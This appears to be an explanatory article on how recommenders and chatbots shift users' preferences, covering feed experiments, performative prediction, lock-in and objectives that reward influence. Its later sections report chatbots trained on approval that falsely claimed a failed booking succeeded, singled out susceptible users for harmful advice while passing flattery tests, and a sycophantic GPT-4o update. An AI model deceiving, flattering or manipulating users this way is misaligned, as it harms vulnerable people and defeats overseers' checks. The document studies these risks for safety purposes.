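Records of the accounts people followed support the researchers' interpretation. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to the chronological feed. The researchers estimate that these people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A brief period with the algorithm can therefore change what a person sees after leaving it. If the change in people's opinions lasts only because they keep seeing those posts, unfollowing the accounts might reverse it. The platform also records each new follow as the user's own choice.

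In an earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it could have missed a lasting effect from earlier use. The same result would also be likely if the algorithms had never affected anyone's politics. Switching the algorithm on for new users of those platforms would help show which explanation is right.

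The result from X also depends on what its algorithm promoted in 2023, so a different algorithm could change other people's opinions or have no effect. Conservative posts made up about 17 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 15 per cent of the chronological one. The change in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

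### Learning or distortion

People can also change their answers because they have learned something true from a system. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a field of moving dots was going to the right. Participants gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. After 30 rounds with an accurate algorithm, their average error was 13.5 percentage points, down from 15 when they had worked alone. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points.

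The effects grew with practice. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, their estimates rose by 5 points. Another 50 who worked only with the accurate one reduced their average error by 3.6 points. People therefore seem to learn from reliable and unreliable systems in much the same way.

People are also poor judges of how much an algorithm has influenced them. In the experiment with 120 people, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their estimates equally. A developer who asks annotators whether a chatbot has affected their judgement may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

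In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the right answer was less clear. The 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures it had produced. These participants then chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28 to 27 per cent.

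The pictures misrepresented the profession, since only about 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Glickman and Sharot therefore treat the change as a bias. They acknowledge that the question has no definitive correct answer, but researchers can still compare the pictures with employment figures.

For decisions between people, comparing choices with a correct answer covers only part of the question. If a chatbot tells a resident how many households went cold under each voucher policy, and the resident then prefers allocation by need, a developer can check whether the figures were right. If the chatbot instead keeps recommending allocation by need until the resident agrees, the developer can record that the resident's choice changed but has no correct answer to compare it with.

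## What repeated retraining does to a population's preferences

After a chatbot persuades a resident, that resident may later supply preference data, and the next version of the chatbot will then learn from the changed choice. Most of the laboratory experiments on influence stopped before this retraining. Researchers know about later rounds mainly from mathematics and simulations, plus one early attempt to find the effect in records of real chatbot use.

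A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the population it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a website that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when an app forecasts light traffic on a road and drivers crowd onto it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

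Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, the data distribution (how often each kind of record occurs) depends on the model the developer has deployed, whereas the standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source.

### Stable models and optimal models

Suppose an app advises flatmates on whether to split their bills equally or by income. Without advice, 55 per cent of people favour equal splits. The app recommends the same option to everyone. Thirty per cent of people follow whatever it recommends, and the rest choose for themselves. The app makes an error when someone chooses the option it did not recommend.

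| The app recommends | Choose equal splits | Choose by income | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits | 68.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| By income | 38.5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it causes. Both recommendations are stable, because most people choose whichever option the app recommends, so a developer who retrains on their choices will keep recommending it. A model is performatively optimal if its error on the data it causes is lower than the error any other model would have on the data that other model would cause. Only the recommendation of equal splits is optimal.

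A developer whose app recommends splitting by income would not learn this from the data, because the data show a clear majority for splitting by income. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The app could easily start with the wrong recommendation. If the developer first surveyed 100 people, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that fewer than half of them favoured equal splits.

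"Optimal" here means only that the model makes the fewest prediction errors. Suppose 80 per cent of people followed advice to split by income, perhaps because it sounded more expert. Then 89 per cent would choose that option, and recommending it would be optimal, even though most people originally wanted the other one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a model reduces its errors by predicting people as they are, from steering, where it does so by changing people to fit its predictions better.

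### When retraining settles down

In the simplest form of retraining, a developer fits a new model to the data that the last one caused, deploys it and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For suitably smooth measures of error, the condition is:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply the error curve bends upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β describes how much a change in the data can alter the curve's slope. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this ratio is below one.

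Suppose an assistant suggests how much of £10 to leave to a stranger, and the developer trains it to match what users leave by minimising half the squared difference. With this loss, γ and β both equal 1. Users would leave £4 on average without advice, but each moves halfway from their own figure towards the suggestion, so ε is 0.5. If the first version suggests £0, users leave £2 on average. Later versions suggest £2, £3, £3.50 and £3.75, halving the distance to £4 each time. The error shrinks towards zero because users still give some weight to their own figures. If they copied the suggestion exactly, ε would be 1 and retraining would leave any initial suggestion unchanged.

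The theorem does not cover the bills app, whose recommendation jumps from one option to the other when support crosses 50 per cent. Because of this jump, the app can have two stable settings.

### From 55 per cent towards 100

The effect of retraining the bills app depends on whether people keep their new views between rounds. If the 30 per cent of the minority who followed its advice return to their original views, each round repeats the first and ends with 68.5 per cent choosing equal splits. If they keep their new views, the next round starts from 68.5 per cent, and another 30 per cent of the remaining minority switches to equal splits.

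A different app could recommend each option in proportion to its current support. It would suggest equal splits to a randomly chosen 55 per cent of people and income-based splits to the rest. Of the 30 per cent who follow advice, 55 per cent would then choose equal splits, the same proportion as among everyone else.

| Round | Recommends the majority's choice; people return to their original views | Recommends the majority's choice; people keep their new views | Recommends in proportion to support (expected share) |
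|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% | 55% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 78.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 84.6% | 55% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 89.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 68.5% | 98.7% | 55% |

People are equally willing to take advice in all three columns. Preferences start to shift because the majority app distorts them, turning 55 per cent support into a recommendation for everyone. The shift accumulates only if people don't keep a view of their own to return to.

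The original framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, as in the first column. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended it to populations whose response also depends on their current state, as in the second column. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model deployed so far, with recommendations as an example. An equilibrium then requires that people have stopped adapting and that the deployed model is the best one for the resulting data (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). A population in which everyone has come to favour equal splits meets both requirements. The app also makes no errors there, so one cannot tell from the technical standard that 45 per cent of people once wanted something else.

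The proportional app is calibrated, meaning its predicted frequencies match the real ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Taori and Hashimoto that consistent calibration is enough to keep a simple feedback loop of this kind stable. Chatbot training often doesn't preserve calibration. In the voucher example, training with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model turned a narrow lead into a near-certain recommendation, much as the majority app does.

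Even a calibrated app can move a population by chance. Suppose the proportional app estimates support from a random sample of 20 people each round, and people keep their new views. A typical sample is off by about 11 percentage points, which moves the population by about 3. The next sample is drawn from the changed population, so the share has no tendency to return to 55 per cent. Eventually almost everyone will favour the same rule, with a 55 per cent chance that it is equal splits and a 45 per cent chance that it is splitting by income. The expected share stays at 55 per cent, even though the population is unlikely to end up near it.

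This drift is slow, especially when samples are large. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree halves, on average, about every 154 rounds with samples of 20 and about every 7,700 rounds with samples of 1,000. If preferences change rapidly in a system with millions of users, distortion is therefore a more plausible cause than chance. Chance matters more in a system that learns separately about small groups.

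### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in occurs when a population's views stop changing because the system keeps returning people's earlier views to them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the loop between chatbots and their users will eventually lock in false beliefs. They support the idea with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real conversations.

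In the mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI. So they count their own beliefs twice, pass the inflated confidence back to the AI, and count it again in the next round.

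If N is the total number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, lock-in occurs when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies the weight of old evidence each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If the factor is below one, old evidence fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above one, the earliest evidence, including its accidental errors, outweighs everything people measure later. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above one.

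That threshold is easy to cross only if the AI's confidence grows with every user it hears from. If the AI instead gave its 100 users a combined weight of one, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow. The theorem also shows only that the final belief will not be exactly right. It could still be close, because the average of many people's early measurements is usually fairly accurate. For a question with no true value, such as how to split bills, the corresponding worry is that early accidents would decide what everyone comes to prefer.

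In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that announced a summary of all 100 opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions became much more alike and ended near one extreme of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

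Simple averaging would have left that group in the middle. The extra movement could come from the loop or from the language model's own opinions, since it played every role. Qiu and colleagues report that how often the simulated people retreated to hedged, moderate positions varied with the language model used. The simulations show one way lock-in could happen, but they provide little evidence about how readily real people would give up their views.

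### A year of chatbot conversations

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older OpenAI models over about a year. They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation and pick out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then grouped similar concepts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree.

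Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest cluster containing two concepts picked at random from users' messages. Two concepts about the same election share a small cluster, while one about an election and one about prayer may share only a very large one. The measure averages over many pairs and converts the result to a scale from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (all unrelated). In a tree of a million concepts, a corpus would score 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair held 1,000 concepts.

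The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when OpenAI replaced older models with updated ones, reasoning that most other influences on users change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could test, but for one of the GPT-3.5 updates the result depended on the measure of diversity.

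They then followed the heaviest 1 per cent of users, adjusting for differences such as language and length of use. Updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of this analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two, and not for the main measure (p = 0.07). For that measure and the two significant ones, the reported figures imply that each update went with a small fall in diversity, of about 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations after allowing for the other factors and for stable differences between users.

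Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Other events around the same dates could have contributed. They also do not know whether OpenAI trained the updates on these users' conversations, and assume only that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. An update changes many things. If a new version declined more political questions, for example, people might stop asking them, and diversity would fall even if the model had learned nothing from its users.

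The measure also records which subjects people raise, not which side they take, so users could discuss fewer moral questions while disagreeing about them more. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that falling diversity is at most an early sign of lock-in. These data do not show that anyone adopted a chatbot's view.

### Advice at scale, and assistants that remember

Model collapse is a related problem in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare features of the original human data. Developers can limit it by keeping older human data or collecting more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, by contrast, study a loop that changes people before anyone records their choices.

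According to a 2026 argument, if many people delegate to similar AI systems, their decisions will become more alike than their values are, and future systems will learn from those decisions. Delegating here means acting on an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or comparison, so asking a chatbot for background information does not count. Printed books also shaped the readers who decided what was worth printing next, but they did so over generations and partly in public, while chatbots can influence people within months and mostly in private.

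Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think this outcome is inevitable. AI advice could make decisions more varied by giving people options they would not otherwise have considered. The result depends on how similar the systems' answers are, how varied people's questions are and how often people act on the advice.

Personalised assistants could prevent everyone from receiving the same advice, but Tomašev and colleagues identify a different risk. In their mathematical model, each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based on the past, and its influence pulls the user back towards that estimate. Meanwhile, changing circumstances call for new values, as when a population ages. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails behind them by a constant distance:

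lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly people adapt to their circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant influences them and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate. By default, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. Raising α to 0.5 makes the lag six times as long as it would be without an assistant. If λ is raised to 0.5 instead, with α still at 0.1, the lag is only 20 per cent longer than without an assistant.

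Users in this model may not notice the problem. They stop using an assistant when it no longer seems to share their values, but the gap between user and assistant depends only on v and λ, not on the assistant's influence. A more influential assistant therefore holds its user further back without seeming to share their values any less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Institutions can slow down too, if they follow public opinion. Suppose they respond to opinion as quickly as people respond to circumstances. Without assistants, institutions and values would then move at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, and with the default assistants, at a third of that speed.

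This lock-in differs from the one in the bills example, where the majority app moves people towards a single view. These assistants hold each person close to their own past views, so a population could remain diverse and still change too slowly. The lag disappears if circumstances stop changing, because the user and the assistant both catch up.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when its user's values fall behind those that circumstances call for. This requires a way to measure the values called for, which the researchers can specify in a simulation but developers cannot look up in practice. The researchers also acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, though their model would count that resistance as lag.

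### What keeps views moving

One objection to all these models is that they leave out many other influences on a population's preferences. People use competing systems, read the news, argue with friends and check facts, and new generations replace older ones. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these influences are stronger than the ones that produce it.

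Competition helps keep preferences varied if the competing apps give different advice. Suppose half of the population uses an app that recommends equal splits, and the other half uses one that recommends splitting by income. If people choose an app at random each round, support for equal splits will settle at 50 per cent instead of approaching 100. If people always stay with the same app, each group will move towards its own consensus, and the population will remain divided even after most people's views have stopped changing. But if both apps learn from the same population and recommend its majority choice, having two apps changes nothing.

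New generations also help preserve minority preferences, but only to a limited extent. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research by Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early-life conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as newer generations replace older ones. Suppose a tenth of the bills app's population is replaced before each round by newcomers, 55 per cent of whom favour equal splits. The share of the population favouring equal splits then settles at about 91.5 per cent, so a minority preference survives but the original balance does not return. The newcomers would make less difference if they had grown up with the app and already shared its users' views.

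Given these replies, complete and permanent lock-in is unlikely in an open society. They are weaker arguments against a large, lasting shift, which in the example needs only a steady distortion and people who keep some of what they pick up from the app.

### What would show the loop closing

To show that the full feedback loop occurs outside simulations, researchers would need evidence of three steps: a system learns from people's choices, its advice changes what those people later choose without it, and the changed choices move the next version further in the same direction. The experiment on judging faces covered only the first two.

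Qiu and colleagues say that AI companies are well placed to run randomised trials, because they control their chatbots and can observe users for longer. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To isolate the effect of retraining, a trial could give separate communities identical copies of an advice system and assign each community at random to one of three arrangements:

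- The developer retrains the system on the choices of its own users.
- The developer retrains it equally often on the choices of similar people who have never used it.
- The developer does not retrain it.

The researchers would ask participants for their views between rounds, without showing them any advice. If the feedback loop affects those views, they should shift further under the first arrangement than under the second, which has the same number of updates. The trial would need many communities, because people who share a system influence one another through it. Three thousand people in six communities would provide only six independent tests of retraining's effect.

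Companies could also learn a good deal from ordinary records if they recorded which version of the system advised each person, which choices that version had learned from, and what the person chose when no advice was available. They could learn how views change without recommendations by keeping a randomly selected group that never receives them. The records would have to include the positions people take on an issue, since two flatmates can both ask about splitting the bills and want opposite answers.

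## Why a system may gain from changing its users

The app that recommended the majority's way of splitting bills made its users more alike only as a side effect, since its training didn't reward it for changing them. Some training objectives do reward changing users. For example, a chatbot rewarded for each satisfied user can increase its reward by giving better advice or by making its users easier to satisfy. An influence incentive is the reward an objective gives for changing people in this way.

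To detect an incentive to change users' preferences, a developer can ask whether the system would have scored as well if its advice had not changed them. The answer affects the remedy. Better calibration may reduce influence that is only a side effect, but if the objective rewards influence, better training will produce more of it.

### One user, two sets of scores

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward for each action in a given situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to people who change. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

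- the situations the system can face, called states;
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the system;
- the actions the system can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state after each action;
- a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, which score every step as a person in that state would.

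Under the transition rule, the system can change the person. The same advice can then receive several scores, so a designer has to specify whose scores count before calling any behaviour the best.

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot two weeks in a row about a noisy neighbour with whom they want to stay on good terms. The user rates balanced advice 5 each week. They rate advice that blames the neighbour only 2 in the first week, but it turns them against the neighbour, and they rate more of the same advice 9 in the second. At the start, they would have rated the second week's advice 1.

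| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blaming advice, scored as it happens | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Blaming advice, scored by the original user | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Blaming the neighbour beats the alternative by 11 to 10 if each outcome is scored by the user's preferences at the time, but loses by 3 to 10 if every outcome is scored by the user's original preferences. More data about the user would not settle which total to use.

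The same numbers also fit a different story. Another user enjoys the feud and wants help with angry letters, which score 5 each week. The chatbot instead coaxes the user into talking to the neighbour. The user resents this at first and gives it a 2, then comes to value the friendship and gives it a 9, though by the user's original preferences it would have scored a 1. Many people who object to the influence in the first story will welcome it here, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two stories the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling one of their own examples, and conclude that a model's formal structure may not reveal the right objective.

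They say that a system influences someone if that person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, and that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best plan has this effect. This definition is broader than the one above because it includes changes that are a by-product of whatever the objective rewards.

### Eight ways to keep score

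Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To apply them all to the quarrel, suppose the changed user would give the influencing advice a 9 in either week and the original kind of advice a 1. Either version of the user would give saying nothing a 4 each week, and the user would not have changed without the chatbot.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Serve the user as they are | Influence the user |
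|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as they are each week | 10 | **11** |
| Final reward | The user as they end up | 10 | **18** |
| Initial reward | The user as they began | **10** | 3 |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as they would have been without the chatbot | **10** | 3 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user as they are each week, with influence forbidden | **10** | Forbidden |
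| Myopic reward | The user now, ignoring later weeks | **5** | 2 |
| Privileged reward | The version the designer considers correct | 10 or 2 | 3 or 18 |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Vetoed | Vetoed |

**Real-time and final reward** both favour influencing users, whether that means reconciling the feuding neighbours or stoking their quarrel. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommenders on long-run engagement comes close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Final reward constrains influence even less, because it doesn't count the user's original dislike of the first week's advice. Ordinary chatbot training resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

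**Initial reward** protects the user who wants peace but leaves the other user in the feud. It can also favour undoing a change that the system did not cause. For example, if a user started out bitter and later softened by chance, this objective could favour making them bitter again. It also does not reliably leave people as they were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant scored by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

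**Natural-shifts reward** avoids freezing people's preferences by using the scores they would have given if the system had never existed. It therefore counts as acceptable any change in preferences that would have happened anyway. If the quarrel would have embittered the user by the second week without any advice, blaming the neighbour scores higher, by 11 to 6. The objective also gives no credit for helping the feuding user soften if they would never have done so alone.

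**Constrained real-time reward** allows only plans under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Balanced advice is allowed in this example because it doesn't change anyone's preferences. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only optimal plan under this objective was to do nothing.

A system trained with **myopic reward** avoids both kinds of influence here because the first week's score is low. It would still use influence that raises the score immediately, and it would not encourage a reconciliation that takes two weeks.

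**Privileged reward** works if the designer knows which version of the user is the right judge. Influence scores lower, 3 to 10, when the original user is the judge, and higher, 18 to 2, when the changed user is. The poet's case is still a problem, because serving the chosen version of a person can turn them into someone else.

**ParetoUD** (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a plan only if every version of the user that the system could create likes it at least as much as inaction. It then looks for an accepted plan that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In the quarrel, only silence passes, and mixtures of the two kinds of advice fail. Even balanced advice fails because the embittered user would prefer silence, although a chatbot that gave balanced advice would never create that user. The objective is more useful when the versions agree,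 such as on whether the chatbot should look up the local noise rules.

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to prove that each objective can fail, but these do not show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. A real developer has to estimate both from behaviour, which makes choosing an objective harder.

### Selection needs no plan

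Training can produce a habit of influencing users without any planning by the system, as long as some process keeps the versions that score well. Today's systems arguably do not plan to change anyone. For example, training a chatbot on one reply at a time does not reward it for accepting a lower rating this week to get a higher one next week.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately but gains it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating is therefore better than always defecting, but a learner rewarded only for the current round should defect, and learners given ordinary training did so.

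The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current score. A learner that cooperated in one round started the next with an extra point, so it was more likely to be copied.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it is present in the objective but the learner does not respond to it. Adding the selection stage revealed the incentive without changing the objective. Even without that stage, a learning algorithm that counted only points from the current round kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous choice, it credited cooperation with points earned by its earlier cooperation.

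They also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article raised their interest in similar ones, and they used the service more when the top article suited them better. With population-based training, the recommender learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Recommenders with accuracy below 60 per cent caused no extra change. Because the researchers programmed readers' interests to change, the simulation is evidence about training methods, not about how suggestible real readers are.

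Companies select in a similar way when they test several versions of a product and keep the one that users rate highest. Suppose two versions of a chatbot differ only in how they treat the most easily flattered 2 per cent of users. Everyone approves of 60 per cent of the first version's replies. The second version flatters the 2 per cent, who then approve of 90 per cent of its replies, which raises overall approval to 60.6 per cent. If each version receives a million independent ratings, this gap is almost nine times its standard error. The company will correctly conclude that users prefer the second version and may release it, even though no one intended to flatter vulnerable people.

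### Chatbots trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what chatbots learn from approval. The experiments started with small, safety-trained models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made replies like the approved ones more likely. New behaviour arose only from randomness in the chatbot's replies, and conversations lasted one or two turns, so the training did not require long-range planning.

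The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed in a way the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the other three settings, it learned to endorse extreme political views, encourage harmful wishes, and leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice.

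At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. In one setting, where users discussed personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and misbehaved only with them. This also happened when the users' descriptions did not say they were gullible. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the test questions lacked those cues.

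The experiment shows that training can turn a small group's ratings into behaviour aimed at that group. It does not show how many people rate conversations this way, since no real people took part. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse, but the training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence of what better long-range training would do.

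The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes openly considered manipulating the user to achieve this. This is weak evidence of intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply.

Paid annotators are harder to target than users. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves, especially if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

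### Ratings in released products

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

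User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update because of these positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

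This case is good evidence against the sceptic's objection, because approval favoured flattery in training and again at release, and neither the model nor the company had to plan it. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report a version trained without the new reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which real users were randomly assigned to an existing chatbot or to one of two versions trained with a moderate or an aggressive weight on a predicted "love" reaction. Each version received at least a million prompts. The moderate version increased "love" reactions by 9.7 per cent and the aggressive version by 28 per cent, but the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

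*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from another production team, suggests a possible explanation. It found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, but seldom for a useful clarifying question. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to say goodbye early or stop asking questions. The team did not train its chatbot directly on predicted user reactions and used them only to help rank candidate replies. This reduces the pressure toward such behavior but does not remove it, because ranking still favors replies that users are predicted to like.

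*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with the chatbot Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions were rated positively more often than usual. When the distortion seemed to have happened, positive ratings were more common than usual if it affected beliefs, but substantially less common than usual if it affected value judgements or actions. Perhaps people can regret something they have done, but have no reason to complain about a false belief while they still hold it.

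Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less distorting reply, so the higher ratings do not prove that they preferred the distortion itself. The ratings also do not show what happened to these users months later. They do suggest that a developer who trained on these ratings would risk encouraging the distortion.

### Shorter horizons

One remedy is to shorten the horizon, the stretch of time over which training adds up rewards. Suppose the embittered user in the quarrel rates the blaming advice 6 each week instead of 9. Over three weeks, blaming advice scores 14 and balanced advice scores 15, but over five weeks, blaming advice scores 26 and balanced advice scores 25. A developer who trains over three weeks therefore removes the incentive to embitter the user.

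Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who can change once and not change back. If the changed person's average score can exceed the best average possible without the change, making the change will earn more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

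But a short horizon leaves out delayed harms as well as delayed gains. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system that counts only today's clicks will keep using such headlines. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons also make systems worse at tasks such as teaching, where the benefit comes later. And short horizons do not control selection outside the training run, as the cooperation game showed.

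Krueger and colleagues tried to block that route by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner. This reduced cooperation to near its ordinary level in most versions of the game. It did not work well in the news simulation, and they concluded that recommenders need a different solution.

### Leaving preferences out of the objective

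A developer can instead write an objective that ignores any gain from changing the user. The simplest example is initial reward, which always uses the user's original scores in training, so the system earns nothing extra from the user becoming bitter.

This removes the direct reward for changing people, but Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. The poet's assistant, for example, changes him while pursuing something else. Krueger and colleagues think having no incentive is often better, because a system rewarded for preserving preferences might stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

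The original scores also go out of date, and if the chatbot has already made the user bitter, any new ratings will come from the bitter user.

### Penalising change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to measure the influence and charge for it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it estimates their preferences and predicts how these will change.
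2. Use it to simulate how users would change under a new recommender, before any real user encounters it.
3. Train the recommender to choose items that suit the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

The random feed roughly approximates having no recommender. The researchers tested the approach on simulated users, first training directly on those users to avoid errors in the learned model. The table shows each recommender's total score as measured by the different preferences.

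| Items scored by | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. The users' eventual choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

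The high sum for the penalised recommender is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The loss of engagement is more informative. It was about 30 per cent, which the researchers describe as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not accept it.

When the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalty still helped, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the learned model overestimated the sum for the original unpenalised recommender, giving 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but a developer using it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough would have underestimated the problem.

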